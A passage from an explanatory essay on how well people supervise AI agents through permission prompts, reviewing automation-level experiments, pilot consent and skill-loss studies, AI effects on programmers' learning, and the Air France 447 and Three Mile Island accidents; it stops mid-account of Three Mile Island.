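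The −.90 rests on two experiments, the only ones of the six that measured recovery. Their taus are −.816 and −1, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. The team also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, which makes a chance pattern more likely. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis with some support, but designers should not treat it as an established threshold.

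A permission prompt is meant to catch a bad proposal from an agent that is still running. Recovery, in the pooled experiments, means doing the job by hand after the automation has stopped working, as the shop's staff would have to if the agent crashed halfway through the clean-up. The pooled analysis counted failures to catch bad proposals, such as following wrong advice, under situation awareness, together with answers to direct questions about the state of the system. Its averages therefore can't show how well people reject bad proposals. Experiments in which people had to do so are better evidence.

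### Approving a machine's proposal

One of those two recovery experiments included something very close to a permission prompt. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Nine kinds of fault could occur, and the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute that the repair took. Some students worked without help. The others had one of three aids:

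- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The recommendation aid also listed the actions to take, which the student carried out.
- The confirmation aid listed the actions and carried them out itself once the student agreed.

All three aids improved performance and reduced workload, by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. Students who had used the confirmation aid had problems when they had to go back to working by hand. The clearest drawback therefore appeared one step after the proposed boundary, where the machine begins to carry out the work.

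When the advice was wrong, however, students failed to check it and followed it into errors, regardless of which aid they had. One likely reason is that all three aids began by naming the fault. If that diagnosis was wrong, a student who carried out every repair by hand was acting on the same mistake as one who clicked to confirm. Similarly, if an agent misidentified real customers as test accounts, having the shop owner type the delete command would keep the owner in practice but would not correct the list of accounts to delete.

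A student could check most diagnoses without much difficulty by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Yet in two earlier studies of a similar aid, reviewed by Manzey and colleagues, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The tendency was stronger in people who had never seen the aid fail during training.

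Some errors occurred without any skipped checks. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that people sometimes discounted readings that contradicted the aid, and sometimes looked at such readings without taking them in. A company that logs whether its reviewers opened the evidence behind a prompt would catch those who skipped it, but not those who opened it and then discounted it or failed to take it in.

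Manzey and colleagues also describe two studies in which more automation did make wrong advice more harmful. In one, by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended an action. Pilots followed its advice even when they could feel from the aircraft's motion that it was wrong. The other study, on military command decisions, found a similar pattern.

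Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite when they compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that would make the repairs itself unless the operator vetoed them. Participants with the veto spent more time checking diagnoses and coped better when the aid broke down. But Manzey and colleagues thought the result hard to interpret, because the veto came with a fixed time limit that the other condition lacked and participants improved with practice during the experiment.

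### What pilots missed when asked for consent

Olson and Sarter's 2001 study is the closest aviation equivalent of a permission prompt, because pilots had to approve actions before the aircraft's automation carried them out. The actions came from air traffic control clearances, such as instructions to change altitude or route. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

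*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another rule of the flight or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out badly, by doing more or less than the pilot expects, or by doing it in an unexpected way.

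Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits that the pilot had stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means approaching from another direction, so the old limits would be useless. But if the new runway is right beside the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the old limits. Pilots confirm that the runway has changed as they requested, so they don't look for a deletion they didn't ask for.

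This kind of surprise can happen in many ways in software. Suppose the shop owner approves a command to delete 212 test accounts, and the database has a rule that deleting an account also deletes its orders. The command is what the owner wanted, and every account on the list is a test account. But the owner could read the prompt carefully and still not know that the command will also delete some old orders the accountant needs. If the prompt showed the command's effects, such as the number of rows lost from each table, the owner could see the problem and object.

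Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, probably the same experiment, in which one version of the system automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some pilots reacted late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was doing what they had approved. This is an example of the fifth prediction, that people called in without warning often act wrongly at first.

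Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, attributed these misses to two problems: pilots could not predict what the system would do, and they got poor feedback on what its actions were meant to achieve. Too much trust in the automation does not explain the misses, because pilots with low trust in it also missed more, as did pilots with high trust in air traffic control. In signal detection terms, these pilots had weak evidence, which suspicion alone would not have strengthened.

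The experiment may understate the problem for agents because every descent contained a conflict. A user may approve hundreds of harmless requests between dangerous ones, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The experiment may also overstate the problem, because the pilots performed worse under time pressure and an agent usually waits for an answer. However, the pilots also missed conflicts without time pressure.

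If consent works this badly, a company might try management by exception, in which the machine acts unless someone objects. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) compared the two levels for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Participants played reactor operators in a three-person crew and followed emergency procedures in a simulated control room. With management by exception they responded faster on some tasks, but it did not reliably reduce their workload. On simpler tasks it sometimes made them feel more hurried, perhaps because a machine that will act anyway sets the pace. Their trust in the automation did not differ overall between the two levels. These results give little reason to expect that replacing prompts with a countdown would reduce the burden on an agent's user, and faster responses are weak evidence that the user would stop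 the right actions.

### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study professional operators in realistic simulators, pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone other than students. They argued that results from student experiments do not carry over to complex work.

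Those four experiments offer little support for a general trade-off. Air traffic controllers in one showed no effect of automation on any of the six measures. Military personnel in another showed no effect on routine performance or awareness. In a third, military personnel working outside their own specialty did worse at routine work with more automation. In the fourth, Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, airline pilots did better with more automation.

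Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of the icing study leaves out an important result. Their table includes only routine performance, because the pilots never had to resume a task by hand. But when the aid gave wrong advice, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and the more automated aid hurt their performance more. This is the trade-off the lumberjack effect predicts, seen in professional pilots flying a full-scope simulator, although the cause was bad advice rather than a breakdown.

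In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported their own test with licensed crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The test compared three degrees of automation in a computerised procedure system with a manual condition. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and the handling of failures did not appear.

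Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when automated help disappears or is wrong. Their most serious objection is that the automation never failed. The failure in the scenario was a plant valve that did not close, and the procedure system kept working throughout. That system was meant to help crews in such situations, so more of its help might well improve the result.

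Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have had trouble classifying the result. Their 2018 table includes an unpublished experiment, apparently the same one, with licensed operators and four levels of procedure automation, and lists its outcome as routine performance. In their 2020 paper, they call the outcome failure performance and state that they did not measure routine performance. Both labels make some sense, because the plant had failed but the automation had not. But without a measure of routine performance, the experiment could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance, as Wickens and colleagues also objected.

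The awareness measure is also open to doubt. Operators had to say how important various readings were in the current state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues argued that a well-trained operator could answer from general knowledge. Someone may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection weakens the finding that awareness improved, but it doesn't show that awareness fell.

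The complaint about sample size is weaker. Wickens and colleagues noted that each condition had eight crews, with crews working under more than one condition, and that the power might be too low to support a claim of no effect. With eight crews in a comparison, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it is larger than one standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects on failure handling. But the same crews showed a large effect on awareness, opposite to what the theory predicts, and low power can't explain that.

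Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the crews' opinions too readily. When asked, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Such ratings record what operators believe about a system and may have reflected a general view of automation, but these operators were experienced and had just used the system they were describing.

Wickens and colleagues counted these ratings as support for the lumberjack effect, but concluded overall only that its relevance to complex work remained an open question. That seems right for the general trade-off, but for agents it is useful to distinguish failures elsewhere in the system from failures of the agent itself. The nuclear study is encouraging for cases where the shop's database goes down during the clean-up and a working agent helps to restore it, but not for cases where the agent has chosen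 the wrong table.

The evidence that experts overlook errors in a machine's proposals is stronger than the evidence for a general trade-off, and it does not depend on the pooled analysis. Olson and Sarter's pilots were qualified on the aircraft but often approved actions they should have refused. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots followed wrong advice even when it contradicted what they could feel. Two aviation studies cannot establish how often software developers would catch such errors, but they are enough to reject the assumption that a qualified person answering a permission prompt will usually notice an error.

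### Levels as a design tool

Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that levels of automation do not help people design systems. They quote an airline industry working group, which reported that several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies. The autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer could each be on or off, and the many possible combinations did not form a single scale from less automation to more. The airlines dropped the levels and let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found the concept of levels useful, and nobody did.

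Permission settings have the same problem. A user can combine a strict mode with generous allow rules, or a permissive mode with a sandbox that blocks the network, and neither combination is obviously more automated. Assigning a level to each action avoids some of this but still leaves out what the agent can reach and how easily someone can undo the result.

Kaber accepted many of the criticisms. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that one objection he listed was that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. He still wanted to refine the scales rather than discard them, partly because designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a lack of alternatives does not make a model with poor predictions useful. They also doubted that finer scales would help, because each added distinction requires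 more data on human performance, which had been scarce for decades. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model and argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

The critics are right that a level cannot predict how well a person will perform. In the ten-level experiment, batch processing was near the bottom of the scale but still left students poorly placed to recover. In Olson and Sarter's study, detection varied with time pressure and the type of conflict even though the level stayed the same. A level is still useful for describing whether the machine waits for an answer, which a company needs to know about every action its agent can take.

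The scales don't cover some design questions. While working on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member should handle that dialogue privately or the whole crew should be able to follow it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. A team that runs several coding agents faces both questions when it decides who sees a permission prompt and who may answer it.

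## Studies of skill loss under automation

The fourth prediction is that judgement skills decay before well-practised routines. Testing it requires studies of people who have gone months or years without practice, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether people lose skills over time. Aviation has some of the oldest such studies, because regulators had to decide how long a pilot can go without flying and still be fit to fly.

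### What pilots forget in four months

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, one for twice as long as the other, and tested both again after four months without practice. Participants had forgotten much of the procedures, which are sequences of separate steps. Their control of the aircraft had declined on only some measures, and never by enough to matter in operation.

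Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, classify the skills that faded as cognitive. These include remembering which steps remain, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal. Casner and colleagues see the same distinction in current rules. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying by instruments, which takes more thought, is six months.

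The 1971 result fits the prediction less well than it first appears to, because people forgot sequences of steps, which are a kind of routine. The skill that lasted was continuous manual control, which has no real counterpart in approving an agent's commands. A developer who hasn't restored a backup for two years may therefore forget both the commands and how to work out what went wrong.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

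Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Casner and colleagues studied whether pilots retain the underlying skills by supervising the automation. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the previous year. Each spent about five hours in a simulator, flying into an airport that was new to most of them. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine requests but never gave advice or pointed out a problem.

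To test hand flying, the researchers removed the automation in steps. First the autopilot flew, but only for the arrival. Then the pilots moved the controls themselves, guided by the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Finally they flew on "raw data", using only the basic instruments. The table gives the share of speed assignments that pilots missed by more than 10 knots and the share of altitude assignments they missed by more than 300 feet.

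| Assignment | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: sideways alignment | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: glide path | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
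| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. That conclusion needs qualifying, because on raw data the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments (38%) during missed approaches, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. (One sentence in the paper attributes the higher rate to flying with the flight director, but this seems to be a slip.) In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand on raw data, and concluded that automation erodes fine control. Hand-flying skills evidently fade too, though perhaps more slowly.

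For the navigation test, pilots had to manage without the flight computer, which follows a programmed route and shows the aircraft on a map. They used radio beacons instead, which all 16 had learned to do and none still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one reached it. The serious errors came when they had to keep track of the flight:

- Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to begin the missed approach.
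- Six failed to fly the published heading after it.
- Four failed to set the course for the final approach.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
- Four failed to make a descent that they had read on the chart and said aloud.

Only one pilot finished without any of these errors. The tables add up to errors on 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%) and 34 of 336 hand-flying assignments on raw data (10%). The totals mix easy and hard tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap in frequency is smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests. The gap in severity is larger, with altitude errors averaging 4,686 feet in the navigation test and 732 feet when pilots flew the arrival by hand on raw data.

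The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made three kinds of instrument fail.

| | Altimeter lags | Heading indicator is off | All airspeed readings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Consequence | 75% left their altitude | 38% left their heading | 94% came close to a stall |

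Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, perhaps because people in a simulator expect faults. But about a third did not look at the working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked them. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar faults.

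During normal flight, a researcher asked the pilot about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% with the flight director and 7% on raw data. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) notes the irony that designers had meant the automation to free pilots to plan ahead. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings (.76).

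Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them otherwise. If so, reviewing an agent's work attentively would be a form of practice. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between mind wandering and errors was .56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could be anywhere from about .1 to .8. Pilots whose minds wander may also make more errors for other reasons.

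A larger weakness is that the study had no test of these pilots from before their years with automation and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. It therefore shows which tasks the pilots did badly but can't show how far their skills had declined. Navigating without a map may be harder than holding a speed. The pilots were also volunteers, who may be more confident than most. But the 1971 study measured people before and after a gap, which makes decline a likely explanation for at least some of the navigation errors.

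### Doctors after three months with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) had the earlier baseline that the pilot study lacked. It covered four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

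In the three months before AI was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The timing of the study makes the cause hard to identify. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. The drop was also largest at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.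 The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's benefit in many randomised trials may come partly from doctors doing worse in the examinations without it. But a heavier workload could also have lowered detection in these clinics, both with and without AI.

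Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because each doctor still did two or three unaided colonoscopies a week on average. If AI caused the drop, it more likely changed how the doctors searched than what they were able to see. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. Such a change would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and retraining might do little to correct it.

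A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched patients, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The study included 53 doctors and was not randomised, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). These doctors, too, may have kept their skills because they regularly worked without AI. In a reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two co-authors reasonably called their own work hypothesis-generating.

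### Skills that people never gain

The pilots and doctors already had the skills in question, but someone who starts work with an AI system may never learn them, as Bainbridge feared for later generations of plant operators. People can usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Someone who never had the skill lacks that advantage, and their employer has no earlier performance to compare them with.

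Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, similarly distinguishes using a skill from forming one, and points out that this distinction doesn't divide people into experts and beginners. A senior developer who approves an agent's work in an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner in that language.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this situation with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

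The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = .01) and did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. They think the group without AI learned to debug by making mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

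Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or debug their code, and their groups averaged 24% to 39%. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and their groups averaged 65% to 86%. The four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code averaged 24%, the lowest of any group, and were also the slowest. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious may have asked better questions.

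Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when AI does the work, but objects that they may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. In this experiment the extra speed wasn't enough. The four programmers who delegated everything scored 39% on the quiz and took 19.5 minutes, while the group without AI scored 67% and took about 25. The delegators' score per hour of work was therefore about three-quarters of the other group's, and they would have had to work about 1.7 times as fast as that group to match it. A current agent may well make its user that fast, but the user may also learn less from each task than someone using a chat assistant.

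Goedecke also notes that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model, and that many participants spent their time retyping its code. These points weaken the finding about speed more than the finding about learning, since people who retyped the code scored about the same as those who pasted it. A more serious limitation is that participants received a flat fee, were told to work as fast as possible, and had no reason to remember Trio after an hour. Employees who expect to maintain the code might try harder to understand it.

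Fan summarises other trials, whose results are mixed. Liu and colleagues found in a trial of 1,222 participants that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 students' unaided test scores by 0.27, mainly among those who asked for explanations. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand school pupils either no AI or one of two maths tutors based on the same model. The ordinary tutor, which gave answers, lowered later exam scores by 17%, while the one that gave hints instead caused no detectable harm. Because Bastani and colleagues assigned the tutors at random, their result is better evidence that the design of the AI matters. An agent that does the whole task is closer to the tutor that gave answers.

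In a newer survey of developers, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), respondents said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less, read less documentation, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. They also reported reviewing fewer of their colleagues' code changes, which is evidence against the idea that using AI gives people more practice at reviewing, unless they were checking the AI's work instead. The survey recorded developers' impressions and did not measure their skill.

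### Which skills a reviewer still needs

Reviewing an agent's plan or command is almost entirely cognitive work, so the closest parallels in the pilot study are navigation and fault diagnosis, not hand flying. The parallel is inexact because an agent waits at a permission prompt and its user can look up a forgotten command. But looking things up would not have prevented every navigation error. Four pilots read out the right altitude from the chart in front of them but didn't descend to it, because they failed to keep track of what should happen next. A reviewer can make the same mistake with every relevant document open.

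One reply is that some of these skills no longer matter. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on making sure the camera covers the whole surface. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing, degraded or misleading.

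People don't need to retain a skill when failures are obvious. For example, nobody needs to remember the exact wording of a database command if the agent writes it and the database rejects malformed ones. But a reviewer is there to catch commands that run without errors and do the wrong thing. A more reliable agent produces fewer of these commands, but they are no easier to recognise, and the reviewer gets less practice at spotting them.

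For the shop whose agent wants to delete old records, the skills divide roughly like this:

| Skill | Does the reviewer need it? | Closest evidence of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering exact commands | No, if the agent writes them and the reviewer can look them up | Procedures faded in the 1971 study |
| Reading a command | Yes, to see that it selects inactive customers rather than test accounts | The smallest quiz gap in Shen and Tamkin |
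| Knowing what depends on the data | Yes, to know that the monthly invoices use the old table | Pilots lost track of the flight in Casner and colleagues |
| Working out why something failed | Sometimes at the prompt, always after an accident | The largest quiz gap in Shen and Tamkin; missed diagnoses in Casner and colleagues |

The second row is modestly encouraging, since reading code was the skill that held up best among the programmers who used AI. Experiments on reviewing itself are needed to show whether people who read code well also catch more of an agent's mistakes. Not knowing what depends on the data is a greater worry with new staff than with long-serving ones. Someone who once ran the invoices by hand may still remember that they use the old table, which a newcomer who has only ever approved the agent's commands may never have learned.

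## Accident reports and takeover studies

The fifth prediction is that a person asked to take over without warning needs time and often acts wrongly at first. People can usually relearn a forgotten skill, but not in the first minute of an emergency. Researchers can't make real aircraft or reactors fail to test this prediction, so some of the best evidence comes from accident investigations. Researchers have also timed drivers taking back control of automated cars, which provides far more cases.

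### Four minutes on Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were supervising the autopilot at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Within a minute the aircraft was stalling, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose.

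The timings below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French agency that investigates civil aviation accidents.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The flying pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 5 and 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
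| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display works again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds; the flying pilot adds full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault was brief, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to one side but hardly changed pitch or altitude. The climb and the stall came mainly from what the pilot did after he took over.

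The BEA attributed the pilot's first movement to startle, made worse by a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. It found his persistence harder to explain. Before the autopilot disconnected, he had wanted to climb above the clouds, and he may have begun to do so without fully intending to.

The cockpit displays made the problem hard to understand. The flight computers had detected a problem with the speed measurements, using a check designed to catch blocked probes, but the crew got no message about it. The messages they did get listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust. They also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An agent's user would be in a similar position if a prompt listed five failed steps but left out the expired password that caused all five.

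The aircraft also lost its stall protection just as the pilot took over. Lacagnina (2012), in *Sustained Stall*, explains that the A330's normal control law, the set of rules by which its computers interpret the pilot's movements of the controls, prevents a stall. When the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to an alternate law that does not. The other copilot read out the change, but BEA thought the flying pilot may not have understood what it meant and may still have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall.

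Later, the stall warning began to sound when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings used for the warning as invalid, so the warning stopped even though the stall continued. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, which restarted the warning. At least twice the pilot responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

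The captain's return shows what can go wrong when someone escalates a problem late. He had missed the events that led to the stall, and the copilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. BEA concluded that he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, but the emergency left no time to do so, and he didn't identify the stall either.

### Thirteen crews who recovered

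One crash can't show how often pilots fail in this way. BEA therefore studied 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. It had crew reports and recorded data for each, and left out several other known cases because it lacked information about them. All 13 crews regained the use of their automation, and their aircraft stayed within safe limits.

The crews had nevertheless struggled with much the same problem:

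- The autopilot disconnected in all 13 cases.
- BEA found no sign that any crew had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
- Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.
- The stall warning sounded in nine cases, only one of which involved a distinct movement of the controls.
- Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents.

BEA also compared crews' accounts of 17 events, two of which were among the 13. Many crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what they saw. Some did not use the procedure because its title referred to unreliable airspeed, and they were sure their readings were wrong.

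These cases support the prediction that people need time to understand a sudden failure, but give weaker support to the idea that people often do something harmful. Most pilots either held the usual cruising attitude or descended, and that was enough until the readings recovered. The longest continuous loss of speed readings was three minutes and 20 seconds. Missing the prescribed steps did little harm because the aircraft was nearly stable and the fault soon went away.

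A flight in November 2003 came closer to disaster. BEA left it out of the 13 because it had no crew report. After ice blocked at least two probes, both pilots raised the nose, one of them moving the control as far as it would go. When stall warnings sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The altitude changed by less than 600 feet, but the flight shows that the Air France pilot was not the only one to begin with a large nose-up movement.

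The 13 recoveries can't be used to estimate a crash rate, because BEA included only cases with a report from the crew, which excluded any crash that killed the whole crew. Even a random sample of 13 events would leave a lot of uncertainty. If one such event in five ended in a crash, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 ended in recovery.

Earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths, so Air France, Airbus and the regulators thought the existing procedure controlled the risk and did not investigate why crews kept failing to use it. A company could make the same mistake if it judged its escalation process only by how often an agent caused harm. It would also need to check whether people had understood the problem and followed the process when no harm occurred.

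### Hindsight and the court's verdict

Readers of the Air France timeline already know that the aircraft is stalling, so the stall warning stands out as the one signal that matters. The copilots heard it along with another alert, which sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and they were also reading a changing list of messages. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an event's outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

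The BEA tried to guard against this by asking whether another crew would have responded the same way. The comparison with other flights suggests that many crews would have been surprised and dismissed the first stall warning, but it doesn't suggest that many would have kept raising the nose for as long as this pilot did.

A company could apply the same test after an agent deletes the wrong data. A permission prompt that looks alarming after the loss may have looked ordinary among the hundred that came before it. To judge the approver fairly, the company could put the prompt into a normal stream of requests and see how many other reviewers approve it. If it instead asked colleagues whether they would have noticed the danger, hindsight could bias their answers.

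All three Air France pilots had practised an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator during the previous training season, so their training records would have shown that they had covered the subject. But the exercise did not produce the many messages they saw over the Atlantic. In *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), BEA also noted that the copilots had no high-altitude training in the procedure or in flying by hand.

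French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that both companies had made mistakes, but saw no proof that these had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court.

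Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the court's wider chain of causes with a crash investigation focused mainly on the pilots. This contrast is easy to overstate, because although BEA's list of causes centres on the crew, its analysis also covers the displays, the training and the failure to learn from earlier events. BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, while the court had to decide whether the companies were guilty.

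Accident investigations are best at showing how accidents happen. Investigators can establish, for example, that a display left out the cause of a failure or that a warning stopped while the danger continued. But because they start with cases that went badly, they can't tell how often these things happen. The same limit applies to published reports of incidents caused by AI agents.

### A valve that looked shut

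The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, developed much more slowly. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as designed, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve should soon have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the light depended on the electrical command to the valve, not on the valve's position, so it could not show whether the valve had closed.

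More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the alarm system did not separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. An instrument showed a high water level because steam forming elsewhere in the reactor system was pushing water towards it. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed.

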